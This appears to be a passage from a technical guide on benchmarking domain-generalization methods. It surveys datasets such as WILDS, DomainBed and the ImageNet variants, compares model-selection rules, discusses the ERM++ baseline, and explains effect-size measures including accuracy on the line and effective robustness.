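**Camelyon17**, the tumour task, has 85,054 test patches from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set holds less information than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues imitated this with test sets of 10,000 images made by altering copies of a few photographs. Accuracy varied much more between models on these sets than on sets made from hundreds of photographs per class. On Camelyon17 itself, ERM's test accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds, and Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs instead of the usual three. The choice of hospital also matters. ERM scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, 14.6 points more than at the fifth, partly because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest.

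**iWildCam** asks for the animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. A model trains on 243 cameras and is tested on 48 others. The main metric is macro F1. For one species, let precision $P$ be the share of the model's predictions of that species that are right, and let recall $R$ be the share of its photographs that the model finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. ERM's macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones, a gap of 16.0 points. Its ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs show no animal at all, and accuracy depends heavily on such common classes. Some labels are also wrong, which puts a ceiling on any score. For example, some ecologists give a whole burst of photographs the same species label, including the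 empty frames.

In **FMoW**, the satellite task, models classify buildings and land use into 62 types. ERM's average accuracy fell from 59.7% on images from before 2013 to 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards, but its worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The worst region on the newer images was Africa, where accuracy on the older images had been 69.1%, the second highest of the five regions. The large loss therefore depended on both period and region, and a test that varied only one of them could have missed it.

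Koh and colleagues then replaced half the training images with images from 2013 onwards, keeping the total the same. Worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. So about 16 points of the 26-point gap come from the shift, and the rest may reflect harder images. The FMoW baseline uses Adam. The FMoW and iWildCam baselines start from ImageNet weights, whereas the Camelyon17 baseline starts from random weights.

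### ImageNet and its variants

A network trained once on ImageNet can be tested on several shifted sets. One is ImageNet-V2, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They repeated the original collection process, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying crowd workers to select the valid ones. The models they tested still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, with a ResNet-152 falling from 78.3% to 67.0%. Sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Years of tuning on the old test set are also an unlikely cause, since the ranking of the models hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. ImageNet-V2 therefore mainly tests performance on slightly harder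 photographs, and it is a poor choice for a method that targets one known spurious feature.

The other variants make larger changes:

- ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. D'Amour and colleagues' networks lost far more accuracy on pixelated images than after a change in brightness, so a tester should give results for each corruption. Corruptions used as training augmentation should not count as unseen.
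- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Both suit methods that try to make networks rely less on texture and colour.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A network that merely makes different mistakes from that ResNet-50 will look better on it.
- ObjectNet shows familiar objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. D'Amour and colleagues' networks scored 50 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

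ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the ID accuracy should come from the same classes.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and other rare groups

Waterbirds places cut-out photographs of birds on new backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the usual metric is accuracy on the worst group. CelebA, used above to test spectral decoupling, works the same way with hair colour and gender. ERM scored 40.4% on its worst group. Both datasets suit methods that protect rare groups.

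CivilComments, the WILDS task on toxic comments, is a text version of this test. It crosses eight identities with the two labels to give 16 groups. Without the split by label, a model could have the same accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The split also makes some groups small. The test set has only 520 toxic comments that mention one of the less common religions. ERM scored 57.4% on them, with a standard error of about 2.2 points from the size of the group alone.

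### Tabular data and shifts over time

TableShift covers tabular data, such as health surveys and financial records, with shifts like a move to a new region. Wild-Time covers dated data, with models trained on earlier examples and tested on later ones. Results for shifts over time should be given by period where possible. On FMoW, ERM averaged 53.0% over all later images but only 48.1% on those from 2017, the last year.

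### The datasets side by side

The Colored MNIST figures come from Arjovsky and colleagues, the other DomainBed figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the WILDS figures from Koh and colleagues, and the ImageNet-V2 figures from Recht and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report no in-distribution accuracies. Their out-of-distribution figures are averages over held-out domains, with the range in brackets.

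| Dataset | Task and shift | Examples | Metric | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit group, colours reversed | 70,000 | Accuracy | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | Digit, new angle | 70,000 | Accuracy | – | 98.0% (95.6–99.1) |
| PACS | 7 classes, new style | 9,991 | Accuracy | – | 85.7% (77.9–97.8) |
| VLCS | 5 classes, new photo collection | 10,729 | Accuracy | – | 77.4% (63.3–97.6) |
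| Office-Home | 65 classes, new style | 15,588 | Accuracy | – | 67.5% (53.4–77.3) |
| Terra Incognita | 10 classes, new camera location | 24,788 | Accuracy | – | 47.2% (37.6–57.9) |
| DomainNet | 345 classes, new style | 586,575 | Accuracy | – | 41.2% (12.8–60.6) |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour, new hospital | 455,954 | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Species, new cameras | 203,029 | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
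| FMoW | Land use, later years and worst region | 141,696 | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% (mixed) | 32.3% |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, new lab batch | 125,510 | Accuracy | 39.8% (mixed) | 29.9% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Lab results for molecules, new structures | 437,929 | Average precision | 34.4% (random split) | 27.2% |
| GlobalWheat | Finding wheat heads, new countries | 6,515 | Accuracy averaged over sessions | 63.3% (mixed) | 49.6% |
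| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst group | 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% (all comments) | 56.0% |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 19,669 | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 (mixed) | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Star rating, new reviewers | 539,502 | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9% (average) | 53.8% |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 150,000 | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
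| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 classes, newly collected photos | 10,000 | Accuracy | 78.3% | 67.0% |

Rotated MNIST is saturated. All nine methods in DomainBed, including ERM, averaged between 97.9% and 98.1% on it. Camelyon17 is close to saturated for some recent models. Standard training in *HypCBC* (2026) reached 94.0% at the test hospital. The photographs in PACS also leave little room for improvement.

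DomainNet separates methods better, with averages from 33.7% to 41.8% for the same nine methods. Terra Incognita, iWildCam and worst-region FMoW also leave ERM far from a perfect score. But these baselines are from 2020, and the room for improvement depends on the starting weights. Miller and colleagues found that, on every ImageNet variant tested, two CLIP models trained on captioned web images did better than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Anyone starting from a 2026 model should first run ERM from the same weights and check that the room for improvement is larger than the variation between seeds.

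### What to write down before testing

The tester should state which domains are held out, and why, before seeing any results. A hospital chosen for its distinctive slides, as in Camelyon17, is a harder test than one picked at random.

The record should also list the pretraining data the tester allows. Web-scale pretraining data may contain images much like the test images, so without this entry readers may not be able to judge whether a test domain was unseen. Camelyon17 has two leaderboards. One is for general methods that start from random weights and use no colour-specific techniques, and the other permits both pretraining and colour-specific techniques.

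The tester also needs to choose the metric in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let them report either a 16-point or a 4-point gap on iWildCam.

The tester should state whether the ID test set shares cameras, patients or slides with the training set. The first version of iWildCam split photographs from the training cameras at random, so near-identical photographs from one burst could land in both training and the ID test. With this split, Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but widely different OOD scores. The second version splits by day, although some near-duplicates remain, especially among empty frames. Camelyon17's ID patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so its 93.2% measures accuracy on familiar slides, and accuracy on new slides from the same hospitals could be lower.

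## Setting up and tuning the SGD baseline

A new method can beat ERM because it is better, or because the ERM network was smaller, less carefully tuned or trained for less time. RSC, which hides the most predictive features during training, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above DomainBed's ERM baseline. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves with the same network, augmentation and tuning budget as ERM, it scored 85.2%, against 85.5% for ERM.

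### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed's procedure has six steps:

1. Split the data from every domain 80/20. The larger part is for training and final testing, the smaller part for choosing settings.
2. Hold out one domain as the test domain.
3. For each method, draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, and train a network with each.
4. Pick one of the 20 by a rule stated in advance, and record its accuracy on the held-out domain.
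5. Do the same for every other domain in the dataset and average the results.
6. Repeat the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, and report the mean and its standard error.

For a ResNet-50, the learning rate ranges from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, the batch size from 8 to about 45 and weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, all on a logarithmic scale. Dropout is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. Settings specific to a method are drawn at the same time, so each of IRM's 20 trials also has a random penalty strength between 0.1 and 100,000.

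The sixth step guards against luck in the search. If researchers rerun only the chosen settings with new seeds, a method whose 20 draws happened to include a very good combination keeps that advantage in every run.

The seven datasets have 31 domains to hold out, so testing nine methods with 20 trials and three repetitions requires training $31 \times 9 \times 20 \times 3 = 16{,}740$ networks. The July 2020 version of the study trained 45,900. Most of the additional networks were probably for the leave-one-domain-out rule, which requires training more networks for every combination of settings.

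### Three rules for choosing the settings

Pooled source validation combines the validation examples from all training domains (also called source domains) into one set and picks the combination of hyperparameters that gives the highest accuracy on it. This method assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. If it doesn't, the method can favour a network that relies on a spurious feature, since that feature also predicts the labels of the validation examples.

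Leave-one-domain-out selection imitates the shift. With $m$ training domains, it trains $m$ networks for each $c$, each without one of the domains, and measures the accuracy $A_e(c)$ on the missing domain $e$. It picks the $c$ with the highest average,

$$\bar{A}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} A_e(c),$$

and retrains on all $m$ domains. The assumption here is that training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains, so that a shift between two training domains is a fair sample of the shift to come.

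Oracle selection picks the $c$ with the highest accuracy on labelled validation examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods. They include it to show how much a perfect selection rule might improve accuracy, and they allow only one evaluation on the test domain per trial, after the last training step. The result can still be too optimistic, because the choice uses test-domain labels, or too pessimistic, because the limit rules out early stopping.

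"Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" can refer to how a paper tests its models or how it chooses hyperparameters, so readers need to check which is meant. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses the term for holding out each domain in turn for testing, and chooses hyperparameters on a validation set drawn from the training domains.

### What the comparison found

In the July 2020 version, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets with pooled source validation. The best of the eight other methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. The version published in 2021 added five methods. Its 58,000 networks were all trained with Adam, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how plain SGD performs.

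| Method | Main idea | July 2020, source validation | Published, source validation | Published, leave-one-domain-out | Published, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average loss only | 67.0% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | Match feature means and covariances across domains | 67.2% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| SagNet | Rely less on image style | – | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| Mixup | Blend examples from different domains | 67.1% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
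| MLDG | Rehearse domain shifts during training | 66.8% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| MTL | Add a summary of the domain to the input | – | 66.2% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| DANN | Make features uninformative about the domain | 66.4% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| ARM | Learn to adapt to each domain | – | 66.1% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| RSC | Hide the most predictive features | – | 66.1% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | DANN within each class | 66.1% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
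| VREx | Equalize the loss across domains | – | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | Seek one final classifier that suits all domains | 66.0% | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | Weight the worst domains more | 65.5% | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| MMD | Match feature distributions across domains | 66.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |

CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.2 to 0.9 points between the two versions, partly because ERM's score fell by 0.4 points. A lead of less than a point is therefore not much larger than the change from rerunning the study. In the published version, no improvement over ERM was statistically significant in a t-test at the 5% level.

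MMD's average accuracy fell by 3.5 points in a rerun, mostly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. These results would fit two normal repetitions and one that failed almost completely. With a single repetition, the problem could have gone unnoticed, or MMD could have looked useless.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Their table supports this for pooled source validation and oracle selection, but under leave-one-domain-out selection CORAL is 1.8 points ahead of ERM. Few people would choose that rule on this evidence, since both methods did better with pooled source validation.

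One reason for the near-tie is that many of these methods contain ERM as a special case. When the penalty strength is close to zero, the method behaves like ERM, and the selection rule can pick such a value whenever the penalty does not help on the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that their negative result holds only for the setting they tested.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, and data augmentation raised it by 0.5. Those averages include two digit datasets where neither change applies; on the other five, the larger network added about 5 points on average and augmentation about 0.7. Almost all of the gain from augmentation came from Terra Incognita, where it added 5.0 points with ResNet-18 and 4.6 with ResNet-50.

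### How the rule decides the result on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by a wide margin or not at all, depending on the selection rule. The table's averages over the three held-out domains come from the July 2020 version, and its results for the domain with reversed colours come from the published version.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain |
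|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

Relying on colour gives the highest accuracy on the training domains, so selection by pooled source validation favours networks that do so, whichever method trained them. IRM's search did include settings that reduced the reliance on colour, but finding them required test labels. IRM therefore beats ERM by 11.7 points on average under oracle selection but only matches it under source validation. The published averages differ slightly (67.7% for IRM and 57.8% for ERM under oracle selection) but show the same pattern.

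Leave-one-domain-out selection lowers ERM's average for a different reason. When the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. A network trained only on the first follows colour and gets about 10% right on the second, while one trained only on the second predicts against colour and gets about 20% right on the first. A network that has learned nothing gets about 50% right on both, so this rule selects it over the other two. This is probably why ERM scored 50.0% on that test domain under this rule and 71.7% under source validation.

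Both methods must use the same model-selection rule. On the reversed domain, IRM leads ERM by 29.8 points if both use oracle selection. Comparing oracle-selected IRM with source-validated ERM would inflate the lead to 48.5 points. On Terra Incognita, the same mistake would add about 7 points to any method's apparent gain over ERM, because oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy there from 46.1% to 53.0%.

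Some recent papers still use oracle selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it with 20 trials and two repetitions. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports oracle results in its main text and source-validated results in an appendix, on the grounds that few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on some target-domain data. That may be true, but anyone who has labelled target data can also train on them, as Koh and colleagues did with one slide in the tumour task. The fair comparison is then with an ERM model that also trains on some of those data.

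### A selection rule tested on new datasets

A rule that rewards steady accuracy across the training domains might find the best settings when pooled source validation misses them. Zaveri (2026) tested one such rule in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The study used separate datasets to design and evaluate the rule, which most work on selection does not do.

Zaveri drew 64 combinations of hyperparameters for each held-out domain and trained part of a ResNet-18 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 200 steps. On VLCS and Office-Home, test accuracies for all 64 were available to guide the design. The resulting rule keeps the 16 combinations with the best pooled source validation accuracy, and among those picks the one with the highest

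$$R(c) = \bar{A}(c) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(A_e(c)-\bar{A}(c)\right)^2},$$

averaged over three training seeds. This is the leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation across domains, so uneven results count against a combination.

Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to Terra Incognita and to SVIRO, a set of images of car interiors, which together have 14 domains. Compared with pooled source validation, it changed balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) by +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains, by up to 2.7 points, and worse on nine, by up to 4.3. The interval includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss, so the study does not show that the two rules are equivalent.

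In all 14 cases the rule had found a combination with a higher $R$, but that combination often did not have higher test accuracy. One possible cause is that the networks used to compute $R$ train on one domain fewer than the final network (two instead of three on Terra Incognita), so the best settings may differ. Another is noise, since the same settings on Terra Incognita gave test accuracies with a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds.

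There may also have been little to gain from a better selection method. On VLCS and Office-Home, the combination picked by pooled source validation was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, while the one picked by the plain leave-one-domain-out average was 2.1 points below. Pooled source validation is a reasonable default on datasets like these, where the look of the images changes, but it can fail completely when a spurious feature reverses, as in Colored MNIST.

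### Foreseeing failure from in-distribution measurements

Other researchers have looked for a measurement on ID data that predicts OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does. A classical theory bounds a model's error on the test domain by its error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) compared this theory with results from many ERM models and found that it did not tightly explain their OOD accuracy.

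Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured the shape of a network's internal features instead. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and then fitted linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The most useful measurement was the effective dimension of each class, roughly the number of directions in which its images spread out in the network's features. Networks with lower effective dimension did worse on CIFAR-100, and the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.95 in five architectures.

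They then took 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights, and predicted which set would do better on nine other datasets. Predictions based on their geometric measurements were correct 73% of the time. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

These tests measure transfer to new classes, using labels from the new dataset, not accuracy on the same classes under shift, so they don't show that effective dimension can replace validation accuracy in DomainBed. But they suggest that someone setting up a baseline should compare several sets of starting weights instead of just taking the set with the best ImageNet score.

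### ERM++, a stronger baseline

DomainBed tunes the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept those at their default values and changed other parts of the training. They used Adam, a ResNet-50 and the five DomainBed datasets that are not made of digits. Six changes turn ERM into ERM++:

- **Weight averaging.** The final model uses the mean of the weights from all training steps.
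- **Stronger starting weights.** The network starts from weights trained on ImageNet with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image. The usual weights come from an older and simpler training recipe.
- **Full data.** Validation examples first help to set the length of training. A second run of the same length then trains on the training and validation examples together.
- **Automatic training length.** When validation accuracy stops improving, the learning rate drops to a tenth. This happens twice, and training stops the third time or at a cap four times DomainBed's usual length.
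- **Unfrozen batch normalization.** DomainBed freezes the layers that rescale features by their mean and variance. ERM++ lets them use the statistics of each batch, which adds noise that can reduce overfitting.
- **Warm start.** The new final layer trains alone for several hundred steps, so that its large early gradients don't damage the pretrained features.

Teterwak and colleagues measured each component of ERM++ in two ways. They removed it from the full method, which averages 68.9%, and they added the components one at a time in this order: weight averaging, full data, warm start, automatic length, and starting weights. Batch normalization was unfrozen from the start.

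| Component | Loss when removed from ERM++ | Gain when added in order |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Stronger starting weights | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Full data | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Unfrozen batch normalization | 0.6 points | – |
| Automatic training length | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Warm start | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

The first figure for weight averaging is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 65.9% without weight averaging, but the five scores in that row average 63.9%, which would make the loss 5.0 points. The PACS score may be a misprint, since changing it from 72.3% to 82.3% would bring the average to 65.9%.

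The effect of each component also varies by dataset, which averages don't show. Full data added 5.0 points on DomainNet and at most 0.7 on any other dataset. Weight averaging lowered accuracy on VLCS by 1.8 points. ERM++ as a whole gained 7.1 points over ERM on Office-Home but 0.7 on VLCS.

The total gain depends on which ERM result is used as the baseline. The main table lists ERM at 64.2%, so the gain is 4.7 points, although the abstract gives it as over 5%. The experiment that adds components in sequence starts from an ERM run at 63.7%, which gives a gain of 5.2 points. DomainBed's published ERM scores average 63.3% on the same five datasets, which would give 5.6 points. All three baselines use a ResNet-50.

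The same discrepancy affects other methods. The ERM++ table takes its CORAL results, which average about 64.6%, from DomainBed. CORAL is about 0.4 points ahead of the ERM run in that table, but 1.3 points ahead of DomainBed's own ERM run. A method should be compared with a baseline from the same set of runs.

ERM++ keeps the ERM objective, but it is not standard SGD because it adds weight averaging and stronger starting weights, which are themselves training interventions. The baseline must leave out weight averaging if the aim is to measure what it adds to standard SGD. A test of whether a new loss is worth adding to current good practice should include weight averaging in the baseline.

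### Why gains shrink on the stronger baseline

Teterwak and colleagues also added three existing methods to ERM++. SWAD averages weights over a chosen stretch of training, DiWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks, and MIRO keeps the model's features close to those of the pretrained network.

| Method | Accuracy on ERM | Gain over ERM | Accuracy on ERM++ | Gain over ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
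| DiWA | 68.0% | 3.8 points | 69.3% | 0.4 points |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 2.7 points | 68.0% | 0.3 points |
| MIRO | 65.9% | 1.7 points | 69.4% | 0.5 points |

SWAD needs validation data to choose the stretch of training over which it averages weights, so it cannot be combined with retraining on the full data. ERM++ without that retraining averages 67.7%, and SWAD's last gain is measured against this figure.

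The gains from SWAD and DiWA shrink on ERM++ partly because both methods average weights, which ERM++ already does, and averaging a second time adds little. Their small gains on ERM++ are not evidence that weight averaging fails, because it is also the largest component of ERM++.

MIRO overlaps less directly because it does not average weights, but it aims to keep a network close to its pretrained state, which warm start and weight averaging also do. Adding MIRO to SWAD on the ordinary ERM baseline raises accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1%, so MIRO's gain is 1.2 points with weight averaging, compared with 1.7 without it. The further drop to 0.5 points may be due to better starting weights, warm start or longer training, or accuracy may be harder to improve when it is already higher.

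The remaining gains also vary by dataset. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Terra Incognita and 1.6 on Office-Home but lowered it by 1.0 on PACS. The table gives no standard errors for the combined methods, so average gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points could be due to chance.

### Equal tuning and equal compute

The number of trials affects the result even if neither method is better. If 10% of hyperparameter combinations work well, the probability that at least one of $k$ random trials finds one is $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 41% for 5 trials and 88% for 20. A method with 20 trials would then often beat an identical one with 5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that going beyond 20 brought no significant improvement. *Moment Alignment* cut the search to 5 combinations per method to save time, which is fair to the methods it compares but makes each result depend more on luck.

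Comparisons can be unequal even when every method gets the same number of trials. A method with extra hyperparameters has a larger space to cover with the same 20 draws. Some trials also take more compute than others. In an earlier part of Zaveri's study, a leave-one-domain-out rule and pooled source validation each covered 100 hyperparameter combinations, but the first needed three networks per combination and the second only one.

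Another common choice is to train every method for the same number of steps. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trains every supervised method for 10,000 steps with Adam and checks that this is enough for training to converge. A cap that is too low favours whichever method learns fastest. Teterwak and colleagues found that validation accuracy was still rising on many datasets when DomainBed's usual training ended. Methods can also use different amounts of compute for the same number of steps. MIRO, for example, passes each batch through a second, pretrained network.

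Teterwak and colleagues compared the total compute used by several methods. A version of ERM++ with DomainBed's usual cap on steps reached 68.4% accuracy. MIRO with SWAD used twice as much compute and reached 68.1%, and DiWA used 15 times as much and reached 68.0%. But ERM++ also had better starting weights. With the usual weights, the full ERM++ reaches 67.6%, slightly below both other methods, so its advantage at equal starting weights is that it uses less compute.

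If an intervention uses more compute than ERM, the clearest test is to give the ERM baseline the same total compute, through either more trials or longer training. If the intervention still performs better, its gain does not come from extra compute.

A plain SGD baseline needs its own hyperparameter search, because DomainBed's learning rates suit Adam and there is no reason to expect them to suit SGD. The search should also include momentum. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow.

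### Checklist for the baseline

- Write down the objective, optimizer, network, starting weights and augmentation, and use the same ones for ERM and the intervention unless one of them is the intervention.
- Run ERM yourself. Don't copy its accuracy from another paper.
- Give each method the same number of random trials, at least 20 if possible, and report the number.
- Name the selection rule and apply it to both methods. Use pooled source validation by default, and label any oracle results and compare them only with oracle-selected ERM.
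- Check that validation accuracy has levelled off for both methods before training ends.
- If one method retrains on the validation data, let the other do so too.
- Repeat the whole search at least three times, not just the final training run.
- Report the total number of networks and the compute for each method, including the search.
- Test the intervention on plain ERM and on a version with weight averaging and the best available starting weights.
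- If test results influenced the design of a method or selection rule, freeze it and confirm the gain on datasets that played no part in the design.

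## Measuring the size of an effect

Suppose that in a fair comparison, the baseline scores 80% on in-distribution data and 63.4% on the shifted test set, and the intervention scores 85% and 72%. The intervention's effect on the shifted data is either 8.6 percentage points or only 1.6, depending on the measure.

### Points, error rates and worst groups

The raw gain is the difference in OOD accuracy, or how many more of every 100 shifted examples the model gets right. Here it is 8.6 points.

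Relative error reduction divides that gain by the baseline's error rate, which gives 8.6 / 36.6, or about 23%. It is useful when accuracy is already high, because going from 98% to 99% adds only one point but halves the errors. It can also make a small difference look large. On Rotated MNIST, the 0.2-point spread between the nine DomainBed methods is a relative reduction of almost 10%. A paper that reports "a 10% improvement" should therefore specify whether it means percentage points or relative error reduction.

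Another option is to measure the change in the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Here the gap shrinks from 16.6 to 13.0 points. The gap is a poor measure by itself because a model that guesses at random has no gap.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal changes that barely affect the average. In a test set with as few blond men as the CelebA training images (0.85%), a gain of 42.8 points on that group would raise average accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the minimum of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If 16 groups had the same true accuracy and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score would be about 3.5 points below the true accuracy on average. The worst group can also differ between the baseline and the intervention, so a tester should report every group's accuracy and size along with the minimum.

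### Accuracy on the line

None of these measures shows whether the intervention helped with the shift in particular or improved the model overall. Separating the two requires knowing how OOD accuracy usually changes when ID accuracy improves. Miller and colleagues measured this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on one, tested every model on both, and plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy.

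They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of a standard normal variable. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale the models often lay close to a straight line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $a$ the slope and $b$ the intercept. This pattern is accuracy on the line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

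| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, from ImageNet weights | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
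| iWildCam, from random weights | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Most ordinary changes to training moved models along the line without shifting it. On CIFAR-10, these included changing the model size, regularization, optimization settings and training length, and training on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the images. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many robustness methods, including adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimization, did not outperform ERM on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and FMoW.

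A high $R^2$ can still leave noticeable scatter around the line. If transformed OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, a typical model misses the line by $0.5\sqrt{1-R^2}$. At around 70% accuracy, that is about 1 point for an $R^2$ of 0.996, 2 points for 0.984 and 6 points for 0.881. An intervention 3 points above the line would therefore stand out on ImageNet-V2 but not on iWildCam.

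Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. Now let the shift multiply the means by $\alpha$, move them a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting the new values gives

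$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Every linear classifier therefore lies near the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, regardless of how it was trained.

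The argument fails if the weights depend on $\Delta$, which could happen when pretraining data resemble the shifted data. It can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. To test this, the researchers added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise of equal strength in every direction gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

### Effective robustness

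Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the baseline trend predicts from its ID accuracy:

$$E = A_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b\right).$$

Taori and other researchers formalized the idea in 2020. Suppose the trend in the opening example has slope 1 and intercept −0.5 on the probit scale.

1. The baseline's ID accuracy of 80% becomes 0.842. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.342, which converts back to 63.4%, so the baseline lies on the line.
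2. The intervention's ID accuracy of 85% becomes 1.036. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.536, which converts back to 70.4%.
3. The trend therefore predicts a gain of 7.0 points from the better ID accuracy alone.
4. The intervention actually scores 72%, so its effective robustness is 72 − 70.4 = 1.6 points.

By the same calculation, the trend predicts a gap of 14.6 points at 85% ID accuracy, so moving along the trend line accounts for 2.0 of the 3.6 points by which the gap shrank.

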